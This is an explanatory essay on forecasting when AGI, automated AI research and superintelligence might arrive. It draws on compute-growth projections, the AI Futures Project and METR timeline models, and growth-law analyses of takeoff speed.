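**Data.** Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), which saves computation but requires more text. Nesov estimated that, for a model that activates one parameter in 32, a training run of the size possible in 2026 would ideally use 400 trillion tokens, and the run projected for 2028 would need 1,400 trillion. The largest disclosed training sets held about 40 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before filtering. Developers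 can repeat text about five times with little loss and up to fifteen times with some benefit, so repeating 100 trillion good tokens might meet the 2028 requirement, though probably not well.

Epoch AI thought images, video and audio might triple the supply. Reinforcement learning needs less human text, because the model practises on problems and learns from its own successful attempts. In 2025, Nesov doubted that reinforcement learning taught models anything new. In one experiment, models solved more problems after this training than their pretrained versions did when both were allowed a few attempts, but the pretrained versions overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

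### Nesov's estimate, year by year

In 2025, Nesov also gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025–2027, another 20% by about 2030, 50% in 2030–2045 and 20% later. These periods overlap slightly, so the table uses 2028–2030 for the second and 2031–2045 for the third.

| Period | Probability | Average probability per year | Chance of no AGI before the period | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
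| 2025–2027 | 10% | 3.3% | 100% | 3.5% |
| 2028–2030 | 20% | 6.7% | 90% | 8.0% |
| 2031–2045 | 50% | 3.3% | 70% | 8.0% |
| Later | 20% | – | 20% | – |

The average yearly probability halves after 2030, from 6.7% to 3.3%, entirely because of the growing chance that AGI has already arrived. The hazard, which is the yearly probability given that AGI has not yet arrived, stays the same.

Nesov expected the probability within 2031–2045 to be concentrated in the early 2030s. If several years of engineering at roughly the same level of computation have not produced AGI, it probably needs something that this level cannot supply. Nesov's median of about 2034 is consistent with this concentration, with about 5% a year through 2034 and 2.7% a year after that. But a constant hazard of 8% a year produces the same median, so the concentration doesn't require the hazard to fall.

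That is surprising in a forecast that assumes a slowdown, but the probability per order of magnitude explains it. Nesov allowed for two more orders of magnitude of computation by about 2030 and another three by 2045. If AGI has not already arrived, the probability that it arrives is 10% during the first order of magnitude, 22% during the second, and an average of 34% during each of the last three. Each of the last three takes about five years, which gives developers more time to find what works at that scale. In Nesov's forecast, this extra time makes up for the slower growth in computation.

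Around the start of 2026, Nesov gave a new estimate with a median of 2032–2033. Nesov expected individual companies' computation to grow two- to fourfold a year until 2029, then more slowly until 2035, and more slowly still after that. Nesov's yearly probability of AGI was highest in 2027–2032, at about 10%, with 2026 and 2027 together accounting for the first 10%. It was notably lower in 2032–2038 and lower again later, when Nesov also thought a lasting ban on AGI more likely.

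The 10% fits Nesov's median better as a hazard than as a yearly probability. If each year from 2028 adds 10 percentage points, the cumulative probability reaches 50% by the end of 2031. With a 10% hazard, it reaches 47% by the end of 2032 and passes 50% during 2033.

Two of Nesov's earlier worries had eased by then. Reinforcement learning had brought a fairly small model to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so Nesov now thought it could probably teach the deep skills that AGI needs. This success also made higher revenues, and therefore larger training systems, more likely. Nvidia's next chips were expected to provide two to four times as much computation per gigawatt as Nesov had previously assumed, because they use lower-precision arithmetic. A two-gigawatt system could therefore stay on a trend that had seemed to require five gigawatts.

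### Whether algorithms slow down too

If growth in computing power slows but algorithms keep improving at the old rate, effective compute still grows quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that algorithmic progress would slow too. The paper measures capability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

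Their model makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, the product of training computation C and algorithmic efficiency A. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by ε%, then

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A).

Algorithms improve through experiments, which need computation E. The model uses a standard equation from the economics of ideas, in which A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. A high β means that ideas quickly become harder to find, and a high λ means that additional experiments are productive. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's computation, it follows that

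growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computation.

Both time horizon and computation grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same algorithms and varied the amount of computation. Time horizon rose with computation in roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales, and a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation. Correcting for differences in how efficiently the developers balanced model size against data raised this to 95%. But most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

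The researchers based the forecast on OpenAI's projection of its own computing budget, reported in the press in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. The more reliable AI is delayed more because it comes later on either path, so more of the progress towards it has to happen during the slowdown. If the levelling-off in the test is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

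We can work out the effect on the yearly probability from Epoch AI's growth rates and an illustrative threshold distribution that puts 10% on each order of magnitude of computing power.

| Case | Growth in computation | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Orders of magnitude per year | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3.6× | 3.0× | 1.03 | 10% |
| Only computation slows | 1.4× | 3.0× | 0.62 | 6% |
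| Algorithms slow in proportion | 1.4× | 1.3× | 0.27 | 3% |

We can't tell from the 2019–2025 data which of the last two rows is closer to the truth. Computation, research staff and algorithms all grew together over that period, so nobody has seen what happens when growth in computation slows and growth in the other two doesn't. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, halving the growth in computation cut growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This result still assumes that AI does not take over the research, and they say their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI without more chips.

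### Why the fall may be smaller or later

Slower growth in computing power affects AI capabilities only after a delay. A commenter on Nesov's essay estimated that if this growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use very large training systems. The commenter also guessed that if companies stopped adding computing power and staff altogether, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half.

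Companies that keep spending flat still buy new chips every year, so Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Suppose the capacity added each year grows 2.5-fold annually until 2027, then spending stays flat and the additions grow only 1.4-fold a year because of better chips. If companies retire no chips, total capacity still grows 1.8-fold in 2028, 1.6-fold in 2029 and 1.5-fold in 2030. Researchers would have more computation for experiments every year, even if nobody could afford a much larger single training run.

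Chips may also get cheaper faster than Nesov assumed. Another reply to the essay estimated growth from chip efficiency, chip production and the share of chips used for training, and got 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown instead of 1.4-fold. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years instead of 22. The disagreement was partly about chip makers' profit margins, which should shrink once demand stops growing rapidly. Nesov answered that removing those margins would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which saves less than three years. If the margins disappeared before 2030, cheaper chips would speed up growth in the 2020s and make the later slowdown look even sharper.

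Better software already lets the same hardware run more AI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These software gains can help reinforcement learning, which depends heavily on running models, though they don't directly make training runs larger.

The most important change since 2025 is the growth in AI's commercial success, without which Nesov expects spending to stop growing. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Serving this demand uses chips that researchers could use in the short run, but it also gives investors a reason to pay for more.

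Construction plans still roughly follow the old trend. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its list of planned sites includes the equivalent of about one million H100 chips at Abilene in November 2026 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028. At Nesov's growth rate of 3.55 times a year, one million would become about 4.4 million over the same period, so the largest planned site is only slightly behind the trend. The list does not yet include most of the buildings that would show whether growth continues after 2028.

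Computing power should keep growing by close to half an order of magnitude a year for the next two or three years. Growth in the 2030s is much less certain, because the revenue to pay for it would probably come from AI that can do a good deal of AI research.

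## How automating AI research raises the yearly probability

If AI does much of the research on AI, effective compute grows faster as AI improves. The milestone still requires the same amount of effective compute, but developers move through the threshold distribution sooner, and each year's growth covers more of it than the previous year's.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose growth follows Epoch AI's rates from before any slowdown, and the threshold distribution puts 10% on each of ten orders of magnitude. Without help from AI, each year then gets about 10% of the probability. Now suppose AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress in the second year and doubles it again in each of the next two years.

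| Year | Speed of algorithmic progress | Orders of magnitude gained | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1.03 | 10% |
| 2 | 2× | 1.51 | 15% |
| 3 | 4× | 2.46 | 25% |
| 4 | 8× | 4.37 | 44% |
| Later | – | – | 6% |

Without the feedback, 59% of the probability would fall after the fourth year. The real effect depends on how much progress AI assistance adds, and the AI Futures Project has built the most detailed model of this.

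### How the model works

The model's main inputs are the leading AI company's computing power and human workforce in each year. In the model, the company divides its computing power in fixed proportions between training AI models, running experiments and running AI coders.

Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do at any moment. The share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so that AI can do every coding task at some finite level of capability.

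For each task, the model adds AI labour to human labour, and humans concentrate on the tasks where they are most useful. If G is the labour on one task, total coding labour is

L = (average of G^(−2) over all tasks)^(−1/2).

Because the exponents are negative, extra labour on one task makes up poorly for a shortage on another. Suppose AI can do half the tasks almost instantly. The humans move to the other half, which now gets twice as much labour as before, and L rises to (½ × 2^(−2))^(−1/2), or about 2.8 times its old level. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, L rises about 32-fold.

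Many coders working side by side achieve less than one coder working many times faster, so the model takes roughly the square root of L. It then combines the result with computing power to calculate how fast the company completes experiments. Even with unlimited coding labour, the company would be short of chips for experiments. The forecasters are very unsure how much this shortage would limit research. Their 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

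The last factor is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and a top researcher has 3.7. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so its taste has little effect early on and has the largest effect only after the Automated Coder (AC) arrives.

Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. Software efficiency S then follows the equation that Whitfill and colleagues also used:

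growth rate of S = research effort / S^β.

A higher S raises effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do next. Since August 2026, the company in the model has also had to train a new AI before better algorithms take effect. Lifland and colleagues found that this change makes very fast accelerations less likely.

The S^β in the denominator weakens the feedback, because each improvement makes the next one harder. Suppose β is 0.5, software efficiency normally triples every year, and AI permanently doubles research effort. Progress speeds up at first, but S never exceeds four times what it would otherwise have been, a lead of about 15 months. The acceleration lasts only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

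The forecasters' model for *AI 2027* left this out, so a permanent doubling of research speed doubled the rate of progress forever. According to the AI Futures Project, with Lifland's parameters, fixing this and expecting less help from AI before it automates coding delayed the predicted full automation of coding by about two years. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power in experiments, and new parameter estimates each delayed it by about another year.

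### From simulated histories to yearly probabilities

The model has 33 parameters, and each full set of values produces one history with one date for AC. Many of the values are intuitive guesses, so the forecaster gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution instead of a single value.

A computer draws a value for each parameter, simulates a history with those values and records when AC arrives. It repeats this thousands of times with new draws, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The yearly probability is the share of histories in which AC arrives that year. If AC arrives in 2029 in 1,200 out of 10,000 histories, the probability for 2029 is 12%. Some of the draws are correlated, so in histories where AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste usually does too.

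The dates vary because the forecaster is uncertain about the parameters. Each year without AC rules out the fastest histories, which lowers the hazard for the same reason as in Davidson's model. But automation keeps increasing within each remaining history, which raises the hazard.

### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

The model still requires an estimate of how much effective compute AC takes. To make one, forecasters can choose a measure that rises with AI capability, decide what level would indicate an AC, and extrapolate the measure to that level. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used three such measures: time horizon, revenue, and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies). Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the model mixed the results.

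The original model used only METR's time horizons. Their growth is well measured, but nobody knows what time horizon an AC needs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether it was one month at 80% reliability or 100 years. Going from one month to 100 years takes just over ten doublings, or about three and a half years at the recent rate of one doubling every four months. Lifland's estimate of the required horizon was about 125 years, while Kokotajlo lowered his from three years to one in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

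A requirement of 125 years makes more sense if time horizons grow superexponentially, with each doubling easier than the last. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo defended superexponential growth by describing a graph of the quality of a piece of work against the time spent on it. The AI's line starts higher because AI works fast, but the human's line is steeper and eventually overtakes it. The time at which the lines cross is the AI's time horizon. If the AI has a head start of 10 points and the human gains one more point per hour than the AI, the lines cross after 10 hours. If that difference in hourly gain shrinks to a tenth of a point, they cross after 100 hours. If it shrinks to zero, they never cross, so an ordinary improvement in AI can make its time horizon infinite.

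A physicist in the same discussion objected that any finite system has a finite time horizon. A software engineer's career contains perhaps ten years of actual engineering, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Kokotajlo accepted steady exponential growth with a lower required time horizon as a reasonable alternative, and the model allows it.

The choice matters a lot for long time horizons. Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour, the first doubling takes five months, and a working year has 2,000 hours.

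| Required time horizon | Doublings | If every doubling takes 5 months | If each doubling is 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 7.4 | 3.1 years | 2.3 years |
| One working year | 11 | 4.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 130 working years | 18 | 7.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Unlimited | – | Never | 4.2 years |

With Kokotajlo's parameters from December 2025, switching to steady exponential growth delayed AC by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the parameter for superexponential growth alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. A forecast based only on time horizon therefore depends largely on a parameter that existing data can't determine.

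The second method extrapolates the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks, and the ECI has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, so their median for the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much revenue the company would have when it first built an AC. If the correct figure is ten times their guess, the predicted date moves 14 to 17 months later.

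Revenue is easy to look up, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Uplift measures AI's contribution to coding more directly, and the forecasters give it the most weight.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the extra speed from AI is uplift minus 1. Lifland and colleagues think the best simple model is that this extra speed grows exponentially. If u₀ is today's uplift and d is the doubling time, then after time t

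uplift − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d).

If AC corresponds to an uplift of U, it arrives after

t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u₀ − 1)).

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. To reach AC, the extra speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to AC | Date, counting from mid-August 2026 |
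|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |

A probability distribution for the doubling time gives a probability for each year. With the other two numbers fixed, AC arrives by the end of 2027 if the doubling time is less than 3.9 months, in 2028 if it is between 3.9 and 6.7 months, and in 2029 if it is between 6.7 and 9.5 months. Suppose a forecaster's distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 5 months and an 80% chance that the true value is between 3 and 8.3 months. The probability that AC arrives is then 26% by the end of 2027, 51% in 2028, 18% in 2029 and 5% in later years.

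The exponential has some theory behind it. In METR's simpler model, AI does a share f of the research tasks so quickly that humans can spend all their time on the rest. Each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour, so this is the uplift. METR assumes that f = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve in which x rises steadily with each order of magnitude of effective compute. Substituting this into the uplift gives

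uplift − 1 = e^x.

If effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, the extra speed from automation doubles at regular intervals. An uplift of 20 corresponds to AI doing 95% of the tasks. METR's parameter ranges imply a doubling time of about 5 to 14 months at the growth rates of January 2026, so Kokotajlo's figure of 5 months is at the fast end. However, METR's model covers all AI research, and coding alone may be easier to speed up.

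The AI Futures Project's full model predicts slightly faster growth near AC, because its automation curve levels off above 100%. Its median uplift at AC is also 32 instead of 20, but using 32 would delay the simple forecast by only three and a half months. The exact threshold matters much less for uplift than for time horizon, because the plausible values are only a doubling or two apart.

The weak point is the measurement of today's uplift. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower.

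People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. If Anthropic's staff overstated the extra speed by the same factor in every survey, the error would affect the starting point but not the doubling time. A METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With a 5-month doubling time, the forecast date for an AC is spring 2030 if the starting uplift is 1.04, and autumn 2027 if it is the staff's figure of 4. If staff exaggerated by a larger factor in later surveys, the true doubling time is also longer, which delays the forecast further.

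### Why slow histories spread over decades

The August forecasts for AC were strongly skewed. The group has since moved its dates earlier, but these forecasts show the shape clearly.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Average per year, from 10% to 50% | Average per year, from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 48% | 17% |
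| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 20% | 2% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 15% | 1% |

Part of the skew comes from dividing by an uncertain growth rate. Halving the growth rate doubles the wait, so a forecaster who is equally unsure in both directions gets a longer tail on the late side. The inputs have a larger effect, because computing power and staff grow more slowly the further ahead the model looks. When a reader asked how the uncertainty would change over the coming year, the AI Futures Project answered that it might grow if timelines came to look longer, because it gets "smeared out over more years in the right tail".

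METR uses a similar projection, in which computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold in 2030, then slows gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. A tenfold increase takes 2.4 years at 2.6-fold growth, 3.3 years at twofold and more than ten years at 1.25-fold. METR also assumes that the research workforce doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year after that, so the time needed for a tenfold increase in staff rises from about three years to 24.

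If a history reaches AC early, these inputs are still growing quickly, and automation then speeds up progress further. Suppose one of two otherwise identical histories needs ten times as much effective compute. If effective compute is growing by two orders of magnitude a year, their dates are six months apart. If growth has slowed to 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, as in the slowest case considered earlier, they are almost four years apart. The fast histories therefore cluster within a few years, while the slow ones are spread over decades.

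### How far the model can be trusted

METR's simpler model is a useful check because it leaves out the most disputed parts. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes no superexponential growth in capability, and AI never fully automates research. In the model's median case, AI still automates 99% of AI research by 2032. This is a more demanding milestone than AC, since AI research includes much more than coding.

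The two parameters that matter most in METR's model are how fast research gets harder and how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Depending on the second parameter, going from 50% to 99% automation takes 3 to 8.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At the growth rate of January 2026, that increase would take 2.7 to 7.5 years without feedback. METR found that both parameters would have to be near the pessimistic ends of their ranges to push the date past 2036.

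The agreement between the two models is good evidence that fast automation doesn't depend on superexponential time horizons. It is much weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback, because both models rely on guesses about how automation rises with effective compute. METR doubts that anyone can test these guesses on past data, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

The agreement between the three ways of locating AC is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three use the same model to turn effective compute into dates. Kokotajlo chose parameters for all three before calculating the results, and became somewhat more confident when they gave nearly the same date. But Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have chosen values that fitted their existing views, and Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift parameters.

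Another objection is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If AC depends on real work and the gap stays constant, AC would arrive nearly two years later than the benchmarks imply, because the gap equals a little over five doublings at four months each. Naam found that the gap was growing, which would mean a longer delay. A forecaster can allow for a constant gap by requiring a longer time horizon on the benchmark, but if the gap is growing, the benchmark trend also overstates the rate of progress on real work.

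Lifland worries about the model's assumption that training data improve in proportion to algorithms. Good data may be harder to produce, especially where AI-generated data are a poor substitute. Halstead thinks poor judgement and alignment could hold back automation even after AI's technical skills are good enough. Today's uplift already accounts for the effort of checking AI's work, but if reliability improves more slowly than skill, the uplift trend will slow.

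Partly for such reasons, the forecasters adjust the model's output. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for AC from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data shortages and mistakes in the model. He had made a similar correction to the *AI 2027* model, from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought the corrected date looked more accurate.

In August 2026, Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The probability for the five years in between stays at about 20%, or 4% a year. But the hazard for those years, meaning the chance of AC in a given year if it hasn't already arrived, falls from about 20% a year to about 13%, because Halstead moved ten percentage points from the years before 2030 to the years after 2034.

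Three months later, the evidence suggested that the model's forecast had been too slow. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. In August, the chance of this happening by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. A speed-up this large requires raising researchers' productivity by far more than 1.7-fold, because labour is only one input to research. In METR's simpler model, research output rises with labour to a power of roughly 0.1 to 0.35. If the power is 0.25, a 1.7-fold increase in output requires about eight times as much labour.

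In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. The cause matters for the later years of the forecast because acceleration from extra chips fades once companies stop adding them so quickly, while AI's own work can lead to further acceleration.

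## The delay between human-level AI and superintelligence

An Automated Coder (AC) or an AI that matched humans across cognitive work would still be well short of superintelligence (ASI). Forecasting ASI therefore requires estimating both when one of these milestones will be reached and how long ASI will take after that.

### Adding an uncertain delay to an uncertain date

If ASI arrives in 2031, AGI may have arrived earlier that year, or in 2030 with a delay of one year, or in 2029 with a delay of two, and so on. Only one of these can happen, so their probabilities add:

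P(ASI in year t) = sum over s of P(AGI in year s) × P(delay = t − s).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the first year of the forecast, 20% in the second, 20% in the third, 10% in the fourth, and 40% later or never. Suppose also that ASI has a 40% chance of arriving in the same calendar year as AGI, 30% one year later, 20% two years later, and 10% after that or never.

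| Year | AGI | ASI, if the delay doesn't depend on when AGI arrives | ASI, if early AGI means a shorter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 20% | 16% | 9% |
| 4 | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | – | 7% | 10% |
| 6 | – | 2% | 3% |

In the third column, the 16% for year 3 consists of 8% from AGI arriving that year, 6% from AGI arriving in year 2 and 2% from AGI arriving in year 1. AGI that first arrives in year 5 or 6 would raise the figures in the last two rows.

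The delay shifts the curve later and makes it lower and wider. It also moves the median by more than the median delay. AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of year 3 and the median delay is one year, but ASI has only a 45% chance of arriving by the end of year 4.

The formula assumes that the length of the delay doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. The last column of the table drops this assumption. If AGI arrives in the first two years, the chances of a delay of zero, one or two years are 60%, 20% and 10%. If it arrives in the two years after that, the chances are 20%, 40% and 30%. The average delay is the same as before, but the chance of ASI within two years rises from 15% to 20%.

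The AI Futures Project's model has a correlation of this kind, because some parameters that speed up automation before AC also speed it up afterwards. Among simulations that reach a milestone slightly beyond AC in 2027, 35% have a stronger feedback loop than the group assumed for *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right. He suspects that if AGI comes late, ASI could follow extremely fast, because companies will have accumulated vast computing power by then.

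### The growth law behind short delays

The argument for a short delay rests on a feedback loop. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Write A for the quality of the software and E for research effort. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used is then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where β again stands for the rising difficulty of ideas and λ for the returns to effort. With full automation, effort is proportional to software quality, which gives

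dA/dt = c × A^(1+e), where e = λ − β.

If e is zero, software quality doubles at regular intervals. If e is positive, each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If e is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. Researchers often use the ratio r = λ/β instead, which is above 1 exactly when e is above zero.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes its values from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The working paper's central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so e is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. The paper also cites an estimate of r with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fitted a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to that interval, which gave a 74% chance that r is above 1.

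The sign of e greatly affects how long even a modest amount of progress takes. Chan and colleagues calculated how long A would take to double nine times, which makes it about 500 times as large, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| e | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.76 | 17 months |
| 0 | 1 | 3.4 years |
| −0.39 | 1.31 | 12.5 years |

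Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from ASI. If e is 0.39, the number hardly matters, because all the doublings after the ninth would together take less than two months. If e is zero, the delay is proportional to the number of doublings, and ninety doublings would take 34 years.

Under the growth law itself, A becomes infinite after a time

T = 1 / (e × g),

where g is the growth rate at the start. Li and colleagues start with a growth rate of 15.4% a month, which would double A in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. With e at 0.39, the result is 16.65 months. Adding up infinitely many doublings in the table's first row would give 19 months instead. The difference arises because growth already accelerates during the first doubling, which therefore takes 3.9 months under the continuous law. Chan and colleagues treat the infinite value as the point where the model breaks down.

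### When discoveries come at random

The growth law gives a single date once its parameters are known, but research progress depends partly on luck. Li and colleagues replaced smooth growth with separate discoveries that arrive at random times. Each discovery multiplies A by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one shrinks as A grows. The table shows how long A takes to become infinite, with e at 0.39 and the same initial average rate of progress in every row.

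| Effect of one discovery on A | Mean time | 5% to 95% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% increase | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% increase | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold increase | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

The length of the takeoff is harder to predict if progress comes from a few large discoveries, because there are too few waits for the short and long ones to roughly cancel out, as they would with many small discoveries. If each discovery brings a tenfold improvement, the first takes 15 months on average, and an unusually long wait for that one alone is enough to make the whole takeoff slow.

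In this model, uncertainty about the date of superintelligence shrinks in months as the date approaches, but stays the same relative to the time left. After a discovery that doubles A, every later wait is 0.76 times as long as it would have been, so the distribution of the remaining time keeps its shape but is scaled down. When the expected wait for the next doubling is one month, the mean time left is 4.2 months and the 5% to 95% range is 2.1 to 7.1 months. The upper end is more than three times the lower end, as it was at the start.

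Acceleration is also hard to recognize in time. Suppose an observer sees every doubling and knows both the initial rate of progress and how strong any acceleration would be. The observer would still need nine doublings to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. That takes 17.3 months on average, which leaves 1.7 months. If discoveries are small, the same test takes 6.6 months and leaves about ten months.

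The calculations above assume that e is known. Uncertainty about e matters much more when e might be close to zero, because T is inversely proportional to e. With the growth rate used here, T is 17 months if e is 0.39, five and a half years if e is 0.1, and 54 years if e is 0.01. The chance that the wait exceeds t therefore falls only in proportion to 1/t, so slowly that the mean wait is infinite. With the bell curve fitted to the published interval, and given that e is positive, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten.

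That long tail applies to the date when A becomes infinite, which Li and colleagues do not equate with any particular level of capability. ASI requires only a finite amount of progress. If e is 0.01 and ASI is nine doublings away, ASI arrives after 39 months, although A does not become infinite for half a century. A delay of several decades requires a clearly negative e, a very large number of doublings, or some obstacle outside the model.

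Li and colleagues describe their figures as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts of AI development. Their model leaves out computing power and data, and nobody has measured the typical size of a discovery.

### The AI Futures Model after the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's model includes computing power and separates the skills that AI research requires. After the Automated Coder (AC), the next stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good research taste when AC arrives, and if that taste improves quickly. In the last stage, AI does all the research, reaching Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and then superintelligence. Superintelligence comes months after SAR in some simulations, but in others the acceleration fades and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing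 power is available.

Extra coding labour adds little by the last stage, so the fastest takeoffs usually depend on research taste. The forecasters ask whether better taste, without further gains from coding or computing power, would make each doubling of AI's research uplift take less time than the last.

In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's parameters, the median estimate was that each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, though doublings got quicker in 38% of the simulations. The *AI 2027* model had assumed that each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The forecasters became less confident in this speed-up mainly because they re-estimated how fast taste improves, using past data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures.

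Their 38% is about half the 74% that Li and colleagues' curve gives for r above 1. The two numbers don't directly conflict, because r covers all the effects of better software on research, while the 38% covers only taste. Growing computing power also makes takeoff in the full model faster than the 38% suggests.

Lifland then adjusted the model's output for the delay between AC and ASI.

| Delay from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's own forecast |
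|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The adjustment for three years is larger because Lifland thought automating chip design, chip production and the wider economy would often bring ASI within that time even if software alone did not. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to move into research that needs fewer experiments.

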